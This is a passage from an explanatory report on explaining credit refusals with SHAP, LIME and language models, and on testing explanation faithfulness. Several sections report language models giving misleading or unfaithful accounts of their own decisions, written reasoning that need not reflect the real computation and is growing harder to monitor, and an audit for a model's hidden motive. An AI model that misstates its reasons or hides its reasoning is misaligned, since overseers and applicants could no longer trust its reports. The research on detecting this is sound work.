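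The original SHAP definition avoids impossible files but has a different problem with correlated inputs. Suppose a network uses the share of card limits in use and ignores the card balance, but the two always rise and fall together. Knowing either one is enough to predict the score, so SHAP attributes half of the effect to each. A lender might therefore name the balance as a reason although its model never used it, but the commentary to Regulation B allows only factors that the system scored.

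Neither problem is rare in lending, because credit files contain many measures of the same behaviour. FinRegLab warns that many methods designed to work on any model assume that the model is linear or its variables are independent, which may not hold for entries such as the number of loans and delinquencies.

### LIME's straight-line approximation

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, does not compare the refused applicant with a chosen reference applicant. It creates many slightly altered copies of her file, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model to the scores, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. In symbols, it chooses the linear model g that minimises

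Σ w(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is an altered file, f(z) is the network's score for it and w(z) is its weight. The coefficients of g are the explanation. LIME also reports how well the linear model fits, which gives the user some warning if it fits badly.

LIME assumes that the network is roughly linear near the applicant. Suppose the penalty for high card use starts at 80% and she uses 95% of her limits. If card use in the altered files ranges from 90% to 100%, it makes no difference to their scores and gets a coefficient of zero, even though reducing it to 40% would remove the penalty. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) rejects LIME for refusal letters because an approved applicant may be far from a refused one, and a straight line that fits the network near one of them may not fit it near the other.

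LIME's explanations also vary from run to run because it generates the altered files at random, so an applicant who asked twice for the reasons behind a decision might get different ones. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) found that LIME's explanations were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs than those of a sampling version of SHAP.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

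Nair and colleagues worked on model risk at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed for a patent on their method. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Group related input variables into factors that a letter could state as reasons.
2. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
3. Replace the reference applicant's factors with the refused applicant's, one whole factor at a time, and average each factor's effect on the log-odds over all orders.
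4. State the factors with the largest contributions.

They demonstrated it on 50,000 simulated credit card customers with ten input variables, modelled on credit bureau data. Their neural network had three layers, of 35, 15 and 5 neurons. They constrained it so that, for example, more delinquencies could never lower the predicted risk. The lender in the demonstration refused anyone with a predicted default probability above 25%. The reference applicant had favourable values for all ten variables and a predicted default probability of 1.6%. The table gives the contributions for two refused applicants.

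| Factor | Applicant with a 29.4% probability of default | Applicant with an 85.8% probability of default |
|---|---|---|
| Age of credit history | 1.925 | 1.785 |
| Delinquency | 0 | 4.476 |
| Inquiries | 1.173 | 0 |
| Balances | 0.126 | −0.328 |
| Share of credit in use | 0.018 | −0.018 |
| Total | 3.242 | 5.915 |

A letter to the first applicant would give two reasons, the age of her credit history and her inquiries. The second applicant's letter would give delinquency and then the age of the credit history.

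Grouping related variables kept the second applicant's reasons from repeating each other. When Nair and colleagues treated the ten variables separately, three of the four largest contributions were measures of delinquency, so a letter with four reasons would have said much the same thing three times. Grouping also reduces computation, because an exact calculation for K inputs needs 2 to the power K scores, which is 1,024 for ten variables but 32 for five factors. It also creates fewer impossible files, because entries that belong together change together.

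A lender can't calculate a group's contribution by adding up the separate contributions of its variables. The three delinquency variables had separate contributions of 1.850, 0.984 and 1.712, which add up to 4.546, while the group's contribution was 4.476. The difference is small here, but *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that the two figures differ in general, so standard SHAP output for individual variables is not enough. The paper also notes that a group may not show which entry to name. A large contribution from card borrowing could come from high use, a high balance or a low limit, and an applicant would respond differently to each.

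The demonstration shows that the procedure is practical and its results look sensible. It doesn't test whether the explanations are faithful, because Nair and colleagues judged them mainly by whether they agreed with the variables' overall importance in the model.

### Choosing the reference applicant

The procedure works with any approved reference applicant, and Nair and colleagues leave the choice to the lender. They say a common choice is someone with nearly the best possible value on every variable, but they consider a percentile such as the median more reasonable. Another option is the point on the approval line closest to the refused applicant, which shows the smallest change that would have been enough for her. But the position of that line is an estimate, and each applicant would have a different reference, which a lender might find hard to explain to customers.

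Because the reference applicant is very strong, most of the explanation for the first applicant is about how she differs from an excellent applicant, and little of it is about why she wasn't approved. Her log-odds were −0.88, which is 3.24 above the reference applicant's. The cut-off of 25% corresponds to log-odds of −1.10, so she missed approval by about 0.22, or 7% of the gap that the contributions divide up.

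Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference applicant near the approval line. A refusal letter should explain why the lender refused an applicant by showing where she fell short of qualifying. One of the two comparisons the official commentary allows, with applicants who only just passed, supports this choice.

Choosing a reference applicant near the approval cutoff still doesn't determine the reasons for a decision if inputs interact. For example, the woman with the short credit history has three possible reference applicants, none with a delinquency or recent inquiries. Their scores are identical because the network penalises a short history and high card use only when they occur together, and none of the three has both.

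| Reference applicant | History | Card use | Delinquency | Inquiries | Two largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long history, low card use | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries |
| Short history, low card use | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | Card use, delinquency |
| Long history, high card use | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | History, delinquency |

All three lists are correct calculations, and each adds up to 9.5. But her letter could mention her inquiries, her card use or the length of her history, depending on which of three equally creditworthy people the lender compared her with. A lender that preferred not to mention one of these could avoid it by choosing a different reference applicant.

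A lender could average over several approved applicants, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* proposes. Weighting these three equally gives averages of 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, the same as in the first row. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one applicant, but the lender still has to decide whom to include and how much weight to give each. According to the paper, contributions that add up exactly don't show that the reference was appropriate. FinRegLab says the choice of reference can matter as much as the choice of method.

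### Reasons that leave out the most useful correction

Suppose the lender compares her with the applicant who has a long history and low card use, and its letter gives two reasons, her delinquency and her inquiries. Removing the delinquency would lower her log-odds by 3, and removing the inquiries would lower them by 2.5. But either lower card use or a longer history would lower them by 4, because the penalty applies only when card use is high and the history is short. The letter therefore omits the two factors she would gain most from changing.

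Shanklin and colleagues use this example to argue that Shapley values may serve applicants badly. If the credit bureau had recorded her card use incorrectly, nothing in the letter would prompt her to check the record, even though applicants have a right to reasons partly so that they can find such errors.

One remedy would be to rank each factor by how much the score improves when the lender replaces that factor alone, but this fails if the network applies the penalty of 4 whenever *either* condition holds. If she reduced her card use, her short history would still trigger the penalty, and vice versa. Both factors would therefore get a value of zero, even though together they account for the largest effect in her file.

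| Factor | Shapley value, penalty needs both | Improvement if corrected alone, penalty needs both | Shapley value, either is enough | Improvement if corrected alone, either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley values are the same for both networks. In the second, whichever problem enters the file first brings the whole penalty and the other adds nothing, so each again averages 2. But in the first network she could remove the penalty by paying down her cards, while in the second that would achieve nothing until her history was longer. Nobody could tell from the attribution how to advise her.

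Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a replacement rule. They say Shapley values are justified if the principal reasons are the factors responsible for the largest shares of the gap, but Regulation B doesn't require that interpretation. A lender could avoid the problem here by treating history and card use as one factor, which would have a value of 4 in either network and rank first. Nair and colleagues' method wouldn't combine them, because it groups variables that measure similar things and these two don't, so the lender would have to look for interactions separately. A letter with four reasons would also cover every input in this example, but not in a model with hundreds of inputs.

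### Tests of commercial tools

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a joint project of FinRegLab and Stanford University, is the largest independent test of these methods in lending. It covers nine tools for finding the reasons behind refusals. Five came from companies that offer them, and four were open-source versions the researchers set up themselves.

The researchers used US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. They treated credit card applicants with a predicted probability of default above 10% as refused, and selected 3,000 of them. Each tool had to identify four input variables that drove each refusal. The models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs.

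Nobody knew the model's true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they found another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named variables and checked whether the model would approve that person. If it often did, something other than the four variables must have mattered. In the second, they moved the four variables in a favourable direction and measured the change in the predicted probability of default. The table gives average results for the complex models.

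| How the tool chose the four variables | Similar applicants approved | Change in probability of default | Refused applicants approved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values (four tools) | 4% | −4 percentage points | 13% |
| LIME (three tools) | 28% | +1 percentage point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 | 2% |

The four SHAP tools clearly found variables connected to the refusals and did better than a test that changed the most closely correlated variables. LIME did little better than random choice, and the changes it suggested raised the predicted risk slightly on average.

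The remaining two tools also used SHAP but ranked variables by the size of their SHAP values, regardless of whether they were positive or negative, so they could give as a reason for refusal something that had counted in the applicant's favour. For one of them, 24% of similar applicants were approved, compared with 6% for the worst of the four tools that used only positive values. Two of the three LIME tools also ignored the sign, so some of LIME's poor performance may come from this choice and not from the method.

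LIME did much better on the logistic regression, as expected of a method that fits a straight line. Changing its four variables lowered the probability of default by 12 percentage points, compared with 7 for the four SHAP tools, although it still did worse on the test with similar applicants. A lender that tested LIME on a simple model could easily overestimate how well it would work on a neural network.

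The tools could beat random choice in these tests without finding the most important variables, and Blattner and Spiess claim only that they beat random choice. The credit bureau also required them to hide the names of some variables, so they couldn't test the step in which a lender turns variables into the reasons in a letter. That step can lose a lot of information if it reduces hundreds of inputs to four phrases.

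### How far the methods agree

Krishna and colleagues called the conflict between attribution methods "the disagreement problem" in a study that first appeared in 2022. They interviewed data scientists and compared several methods on the same predictions. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and practitioners tended to resolve these disagreements with rules of thumb.

Blattner and Spiess measured how much two tools disagreed about credit refusals by counting how many of the four variables from each tool matched for the same applicant and model.

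| Pairs of tools | Logistic regression | Complex models | Complex models, after grouping variables by description |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine tools | 1.76 | 0.74 | 1.50 |
| Tools using the largest positive SHAP values | 2.38 | 1.79 | 2.25 |
| LIME tools | 1.14 | 0.31 | 1.51 |

On complex models, two tools chosen at random from the nine usually shared at most one reason. Even the four best tools, which all used versions of the same method, agreed on fewer than two out of four reasons. An applicant could therefore receive mostly different reasons for the same refusal, depending on which of these four the lender used.

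Blattner and Spiess are more optimistic. They say most of the disagreement among the good tools disappears once related variables, such as different kinds of mortgage delinquency, are taken into account, but their figures only partly support this. Grouping the variables into 14 categories by description raised agreement among the four best tools from 1.79 to 2.25. Grouping them by type of loan raised it to 3.10, but there were only four of those categories, and "credit card" would hardly be a specific reason. Broad categories also make tools agree more often by chance. The LIME tools agreed almost five times as often after grouping by description, although they had done little better than random choice on complex models.

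Tools based on the same method can share its errors, so agreement would not prove that they were right. Some disagreement is harmless if the tools select different variables that carry nearly the same information. For the four best tools, the correlation between the variables they selected averaged 0.45, compared with 0.17 for random pairs. The variables were often related, but a correlation of 0.45 is too low to treat them as interchangeable.

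More recent measurements suggest that the ranking of inputs can be more stable than the values used to rank them. Patel kept a model fixed and replaced one continuous input with a small number of bands, as a lender might do by recording income in ranges. In 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the setup, the SHAP values changed substantially although the predicted class stayed the same. But the order of the inputs barely changed, and the top three stayed the same. This kind of change would therefore affect a letter that only lists reasons less than one that says how much each reason mattered. The order can still differ between methods, as it did on Pratama and Tseng's credit model, where SHAP and LIME mostly agreed on which ten inputs were most important overall but ranked them differently.

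FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) concludes from the tests that some methods give reliable information about a model, but that none is best for every regulatory task. For refusal letters, the evidence favours SHAP with positive values over LIME, at least for complex models. The evidence is much weaker that a particular list of four factors contains the four most important ones.

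### From a reason to an approval

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argued that an explanation that highlights a few factors is useful to an applicant only if several easily overlooked assumptions hold. A change in a factor has to correspond to something she can do, and it must not have important effects on the rest of her life. Someone also has to decide how to compare different kinds of change, such as two more years of credit history and a 10-point fall in card use. The spread of each variable in the training data provides a common scale, but it doesn't show how hard either change would be for her. The model also has to stay much the same until she applies again.

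Blattner and Spiess tested part of this by asking companies to find changes that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. They told the companies which variables could change in that time and how much those variables usually changed. On average, the suggested changes would have led to approval for 80% of applicants under the logistic regression, 36% under a complex tree-based model and 27% under the large neural network. The most successful tool for the neural network reached 73%, but it suggested an average of 538 changes per applicant, many of them larger than any change in the data.

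These figures may overstate or understate what applicants could achieve, because entries in a credit file don't change independently. Paying down a card lowers both current and average card use, so one action could improve several inputs. But if an applicant followed the advice by taking out a personal loan to pay off her cards, her loan balance would rise as her card use fell, and her score might improve much less than she expected from the attribution.

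## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Nobody has a list of the true reasons for a credit network's decisions to check an explanation against. The audit of Claude Haiku 3.5 was different because the researchers knew which hidden motive the auditors should find.

Tests of faithfulness check whether a prediction that should hold if the explanation is accurate does hold. For example, if an explanation attributes a poor score to a delinquency, deleting the delinquency should improve the score. But the same explanation implies several predictions, and some may hold when others don't.

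### Three common tests

In the formulas below, x is the refused applicant's file and s(x) is the score that counts towards refusal, in this case her log-odds of default.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests the numbers in an attribution. The tester changes the file by some amount I and compares the actual change in the score with the change that the attribution φ predicts:

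infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ·I means multiplying the change in each entry by that entry's attribution and adding up the results. An infidelity of 0 means every prediction was exactly right.

DeYoung and colleagues introduced two other tests in 2020, for explanations that only list the important inputs. They designed them for text, where the tester deletes words. In a credit file, the tester would replace entries with those of a reference applicant. If R is the list of named entries, then

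sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R replaced)

Confusingly, a good explanation has low sufficiency, because the entries it names should give almost the same score on their own as the whole file does. It also has high comprehensiveness, because removing those entries should lower the score a lot.

### Two letters to the same applicant

The network in the earlier example adds 4 to an applicant's log-odds if she has both a short credit history and high card use, 3 if she has a delinquency, and 2.5 if she has recent inquiries. An applicant with all four problems is therefore 9.5 above a reference applicant with none. Suppose the lender refuses anyone more than 3.5 above the reference. In its letter to her, the lender could cite either her delinquency and inquiries, which have the largest Shapley values, or her delinquency and card use.

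| Reasons in the letter | Log-odds above reference with only these problems | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Log-odds above reference without these problems | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 (refused) | 4 | 4 (refused) | 5.5 |
| Delinquency, card use | 3 (approved) | 6.5 | 2.5 (approved) | 7 |

The first letter does better on sufficiency, because the delinquency and inquiries it cites would have been enough for a refusal on their own. But the lender would still refuse the applicant if she corrected both. The second letter does better on comprehensiveness, because she would be approved if she corrected the delinquency and card use it cites, even though those two would not have been enough for a refusal on their own.

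Infidelity can rank two attributions in opposite orders depending on which changes the tester makes. Her Shapley values are 2 for history, 2 for card use, 3 for the delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. An alternative attribution gives each entry the improvement from correcting it alone, which is 4, 4, 3 and 2.5 in the same order. If the tester corrects one entry at a time, the alternative has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 2. If the tester corrects all four at once, the score falls by 9.5, which is the sum of the Shapley values, so their infidelity is 0. The alternative values add up to 13.5, which is 4 too many, so their infidelity is 4 squared, or 16.

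Shanklin and colleagues prove that all three tests can conflict by constructing a score with four inputs and three attributions for it, where each test ranks a different attribution first. Adding an input never lowers this score, so the conflict doesn't depend on a network that behaves strangely.

Blattner and Spiess's tests on real credit data gave a similar result. The best SHAP tools did very well on the test with similar applicants, which is close to sufficiency. In the other test, which is closer to comprehensiveness, improving the four named variables seldom got a refused applicant approved. A vendor that reported only the first result would make its tool look much better than one that reported only the second.

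### Matching the test to the use

Shanklin and colleagues break each test into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what result counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. They rewrote eight published tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The table describes six of these tests in terms of a credit file.

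| Test | Altered files | What counts in the explanation's favour | How results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Entries changed at random | The attribution predicts the change in score | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | A random set of entries replaced | Larger attributions go with larger falls in score | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Named entries replaced | The score falls | Single comparison |
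| Prediction gap on important inputs | Random changes to the highest-ranked entries | The score moves in either direction | Average |
| Sufficiency | All other entries replaced | The score stays high | Single comparison |
| Prediction gap on unimportant inputs | Random changes to all other entries | The score hardly moves | Average |

Small differences between these tests can matter in lending. For example, the prediction gap on important inputs ignores whether the prediction rises or falls, so it could miss the error that tools make when they rank variables only by the size of their SHAP values.

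Shanklin and colleagues argue against choosing the most accurate of these tests and discarding the rest, because the tests measure different things. Each compares an explanation with the model's behaviour, but they depend on different interpretations of the explanation. An explanation that only lists "delinquency and card use" might mean that these problems were enough for a refusal, or that the lender would have approved the applicant without them.

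Whoever chooses a test therefore needs to justify it by how the explanation will be used. Shanklin and colleagues look at what the explanation is supposed to explain, what rules apply to it, and what purposes it serves. For adverse action notices, they point to two purposes, discouraging discrimination and helping applicants correct errors or improve their chances next time. A Senate report on the 1976 amendments to ECOA argued that lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain their decisions. This can only work if the explanations are faithful, because otherwise a lender could refuse someone because of her race and write that her credit history was too short.

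These considerations support using a reference applicant near the approval line, as Shanklin and colleagues recommend. They leave two of the three choices, what should count as a good result and how to combine results, to future work.

Comprehensiveness seems to be the better measure for helping applicants, since the letter that did better on it named two problems that the applicant could correct to get approved. The rule against omitting a principal reason also supports using it. If the lender would still refuse her after she had corrected everything in the letter, the letter may well have left out something important. But if an applicant has many serious problems, a letter could fail this test whichever four reasons the lender chose, so a failure would not prove that the lender had chosen badly.

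The framework covers only attributions and lists of inputs. To test a language model's paragraph in the same way, someone would first have to decide which inputs it mentions and what it implies about each.

### Are the tests reliable enough?

Some researchers draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues quote two papers from 2025. In one, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues wrote that some of these tests "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". In the other, Azzolin and colleagues, who studied networks that process graphs, questioned whether faithfulness was "a sensible design goal".

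If two tests disagree because they measure different things, deciding what to measure resolves the disagreement, but it doesn't fix a test that measures its target badly. For example, deleting words from a sentence can produce an input as artificial as the impossible credit files that arise in Shapley calculations, and the model's score may then change only because the input is strange.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, deal with this by making faithfulness depend on two conditions. One is agreement, which means that the attribution predicts the effect of a change to within a tolerance ξ set in advance:

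|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

The other is validity, which means that the model's training has prepared it for the kind of altered inputs used in the test. The paper presents a language model from the company Guide Labs that is trained to fill in hidden words. A sentence with a hidden word is therefore a normal input for this model, so the tester can hide a word to find out how much it mattered.

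Guide Labs has an interest in this definition, because its model meets the validity condition by design. But the condition is sensible, and a lender could meet it by training its network on files with some entries blanked out at random. The lender could also avoid artificial files by testing with real applicants who differ in only a few entries. A US lender can't give up on faithfulness, because Regulation B requires accurate reasons however hard accuracy is to measure.

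### Predicting the model's next answer

A different test measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with a similar input. OpenAI used the same idea to score descriptions of neurons by how well they predicted the neurons' activations. The test doesn't require an attribution or a list, so it also works for explanations in ordinary prose.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, the observer reads an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output for that input. In counterfactual simulation, the observer also sees the original output and predicts what the model will do when the input changes. Counterfactual simulation is harder to pass by accident, because an explanation of a refusal usually reveals the refusal, which is the output the observer has to predict in forward simulation.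 It would also expose the weakness of the letter about the delinquency and inquiries, since a reader would probably expect the network to approve the same applicant without those two problems, when it would still refuse.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used counterfactual simulation to test language models' explanations of their own answers. They turned seven public datasets into yes-or-no questions. Six contain short descriptions of people, with questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or diabetes, whether an employee will leave soon, or whether someone in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. The seventh contains moral dilemmas in which a vehicle must hit one of two groups.

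The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. The researchers then chose a second question from the same dataset, so most of the altered inputs came from real records. The second question was usually about a person whose description differed in one or two entries. Five language models, acting as observers, saw the first answer and predicted the tested model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset.

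The result is the share of the observers' errors that the explanation removed:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so the normalised gain was 0.0955 / 0.275, or about 35%. The table gives results for seven of the models.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Highly misleading explanations |
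|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

All 18 models had a positive gain overall, between 11% and 37%. The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not consistently better. The gains also varied between datasets, from an average of 6% on the moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. On the moral dilemmas, explanations by Gemma 3 12B made the observers' predictions worse, with a gain of −30%.

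Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 7% of cases for the frontier models and about 15% for the smallest model. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

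The definition doesn't require any observer to have been right before reading the explanation, so some of the 7% may be hard cases in which the explanation failed to help. Some models also give different answers when asked the same question again, so no explanation could predict their answers perfectly. Even an observer who knew the most likely answer to every question would have had a gain of only 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Both are still far above the actual gains of about 35%.

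In the income questions, highly misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. This is mildly reassuring for lending because it gives no sign that the models concealed their use of those three characteristics. But nobody had trained or instructed the models to conceal anything, and Mayne and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results apply to models that try to hide their reasoning.

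They also warn that the gain is an average, so it may not be enough for uses that depend on the worst case. Accurate letters to other applicants don't help an applicant who receives a highly misleading one.

### Explanations by another model

The gain might come from having any sensible explanation to read. Without one, the observers too often expected the model to change its answer between the two questions. Explanations made this mistake about a third to a half less common, but a text that merely made the first answer sound well founded could have the same effect.

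Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were consistently better, but only slightly.

| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
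| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models have some knowledge of their own decisions that an outside model lacks. The table supports this, but another model's explanation still provided about nine-tenths of the gain. This is probably because these language models learned from similar text and judge such questions in similar ways. If so, one can explain another's answer fairly well by explaining its own.

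This would not work for a credit network that has learned from repayment records. A language model might expect a recently repaid loan to help an applicant even if the network counts it against her. The high scores for outside explanations are therefore weak evidence that a language model could explain a credit network from a single decision.

Mayne and colleagues go too far when they say that external explanation methods can't replicate the advantage of self-knowledge. Their outside models saw only one question and one answer. An explainer with access to a credit network could run it on hundreds of altered files before writing an explanation, and might well explain the network better than the network would explain itself if it could write.

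Language models used as observers may also poorly reflect what people would learn from an explanation. The two strongest observers gained about 5 percentage points in accuracy and the other three gained 11 or 12, so the gain depends on the observer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used human participants as well as language models. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too, although the results cover only one subject area.

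### Training models to explain themselves

If models explain themselves imperfectly, training might improve them. The obstacle is again that nobody has a supply of true explanations to train on. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, made substitutes by measuring how much each word in a text affected the model's answer:

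influence of a word = p(answer, given the text) − p(answer, given the text with the word hidden)

Researchers trained two versions of Tulu-2, an older and fairly small language model, to name the most influential word in a text. They then asked the models for the most important word in new texts, hid that word and checked whether the answer changed. This test measures the comprehensiveness of an explanation that names a single word.

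On the task of judging whether a text was positive or negative, the share of explanations that passed this check rose from 12% to 30% for the smaller model and from 14% to 26% for the larger one. Training on correct answers to the original questions had almost no effect on the pass rate. The smaller model's 30% is close to the 34% pass rate of the explanations used to train it, which was low because hiding one word often isn't enough to change an answer.

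The improvement generally carried over to other kinds of explanation, though the score fell in a few combinations of task and explanation style. A model trained to name important words also became better at rewriting a text to reverse its own answer, which suggests that it had learned more than a format. But the training examples came from the same hide-a-word procedure as the main test, so some of the improvement may be specific to that test.

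*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no consistent benefit from training when models explained unusual behaviour or mistakes in response to open-ended prompts. Five observers, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, tried to predict the models' behaviour. Before training, explanations by two Qwen models didn't help the observers. After training, the explanations helped the weak observers but made the strong ones less accurate. The trained models wrote confident, specific statements about what would change their behaviour, and these were often wrong.

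These results probably differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the questions were of a different kind. A patient's description has about ten entries, and an explanation can list the ones that mattered, whereas an open-ended prompt has no fixed list of entries. A credit file is closer to the patient's description in this respect, although some credit models use hundreds of inputs.

### Written reasoning as evidence

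Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The model can use this chain of thought to reach its answer, so it seems better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. But Madsen and colleagues point out that ordinary training doesn't tie the text to the computation that produces the answer. A model can write convincing steps and still reach its answer for other reasons.

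The reasoning is not necessarily more useful to a reader either. Mayne and colleagues compared it with the explanations that Qwen 3 models gave to users, and observers made better predictions from the explanations. The observers may have had trouble finding the relevant parts of the reasoning, which averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations.

Researchers often test written reasoning by putting a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. More capable models follow such hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. In its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted by Mayne and colleagues, Anthropic admitted that it had no workable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor, so this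 kind of evidence may be getting weaker as models improve.

A language model's written reasoning matters most to a lender that lets the model make the credit decision. If a separate network scored the applicant, the reasoning could only show how the language model wrote its explanation. An auditor might learn from it that the language model had misread an attribution, but not why the network gave the applicant a low score.

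## Language models that write the reasons for a credit decision

A lender can give a language model an attribution to reword, or give it only the application and the score and have it infer the reasons.

### Copying a ranking and guessing one

*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* compares these two jobs on the same loans. The researchers used 39,239 loans made between 2007 and 2011 by the US online lender LendingClub, each with 24 input variables. They trained two credit models to predict default, a logistic regression and a model that combines many decision trees. For 500 test loans, they ranked the inputs by their contribution to each model's prediction, using SHAP for the tree model. The language models were GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

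In the copying test, the language models received the 24 names in order of importance and had to return them in the same order. They made one mistake in 3,000 outputs, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months".

This test was about as easy as a rewording task can be. The prompt told the language models not to use their knowledge of credit to reorder the inputs, and it left out the applicant's data, which might have led them to do so. The list didn't show whether each input helped or hurt the applicant, so the models couldn't reverse an effect. They also didn't have to write sentences, so the test can't show whether they would have stayed accurate in prose.

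In the guessing test, the language models received the applicant's 24 values and the predicted probability of default, and had to name the four inputs that contributed most to the prediction. Choosing at random would get 4/24, or 17%, of the reference list right on average. In a second version of the test, the prompt also contained two solved examples, the loans with the highest and lowest predicted risk in the training data. The table gives the average share of the four inputs that each language model got right.

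| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | Tree model, no examples | Tree model, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Without examples, no answer for any loan contained all four inputs. With examples, 21 answers out of 3,000 did.

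Three of the results are well below chance, so the language models weren't guessing at random. They probably chose inputs that usually matter in lending, while the credit models relied on other inputs. The reference list may also partly explain the low results. For the logistic regression, the researchers multiplied each weight by the applicant's own value without subtracting a reference applicant's value. Unless they had already centred the inputs, a variable with large values, such as a credit score in the hundreds, would rank high for almost everyone. Two examples would then help a lot by showing which inputs usually come first, and they did help most with the logistic regression.

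None of these language models is current, and newer ones may guess better. But two networks can give an applicant the same probability of default for different reasons, and a language model would then get the same prompt for both.

### An applicant whose reasons came out backwards

Pratama and Tseng gave their language model the attribution and much more information than a list of names. Their credit model combines four tree-based models with a neural network, and they trained it on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. To explain a prediction, they compute SHAP and LIME values, put both on the same scale and average them. They then give the four factors with the largest averages to Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model that Microsoft released in 2023. Phi-2 is small enough to run on the same hardware as the credit model.

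The prompt contained the predicted probability, a risk level of high, moderate or low, and the applicant's whole file. It listed the four factors, each with a number and the word "increases" or "decreases". It also named the five inputs that mattered most across all applicants and the three the credit model was most sensitive to. Phi-2 had to state the risk level and key factors in two or three sentences, compare the case with typical patterns and recommend what to do.

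The applicant in the audited case was 34, rented a home, earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit bureau had no record of a past default. The model estimated a 94% probability of default, and in the attribution, the size of the loan was by far the largest reason. Phi-2 wrote that the risk was high "due to their age, income, and home ownership status", and that the purpose of the loan increased it further.

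| Factor | Effect on risk in the attribution | Effect on risk in Phi-2's text |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raises it | Not mentioned |
| Renting a home | Raises it | Raises it |
| Business venture | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Income | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Age | Lowers it slightly | Raises it |

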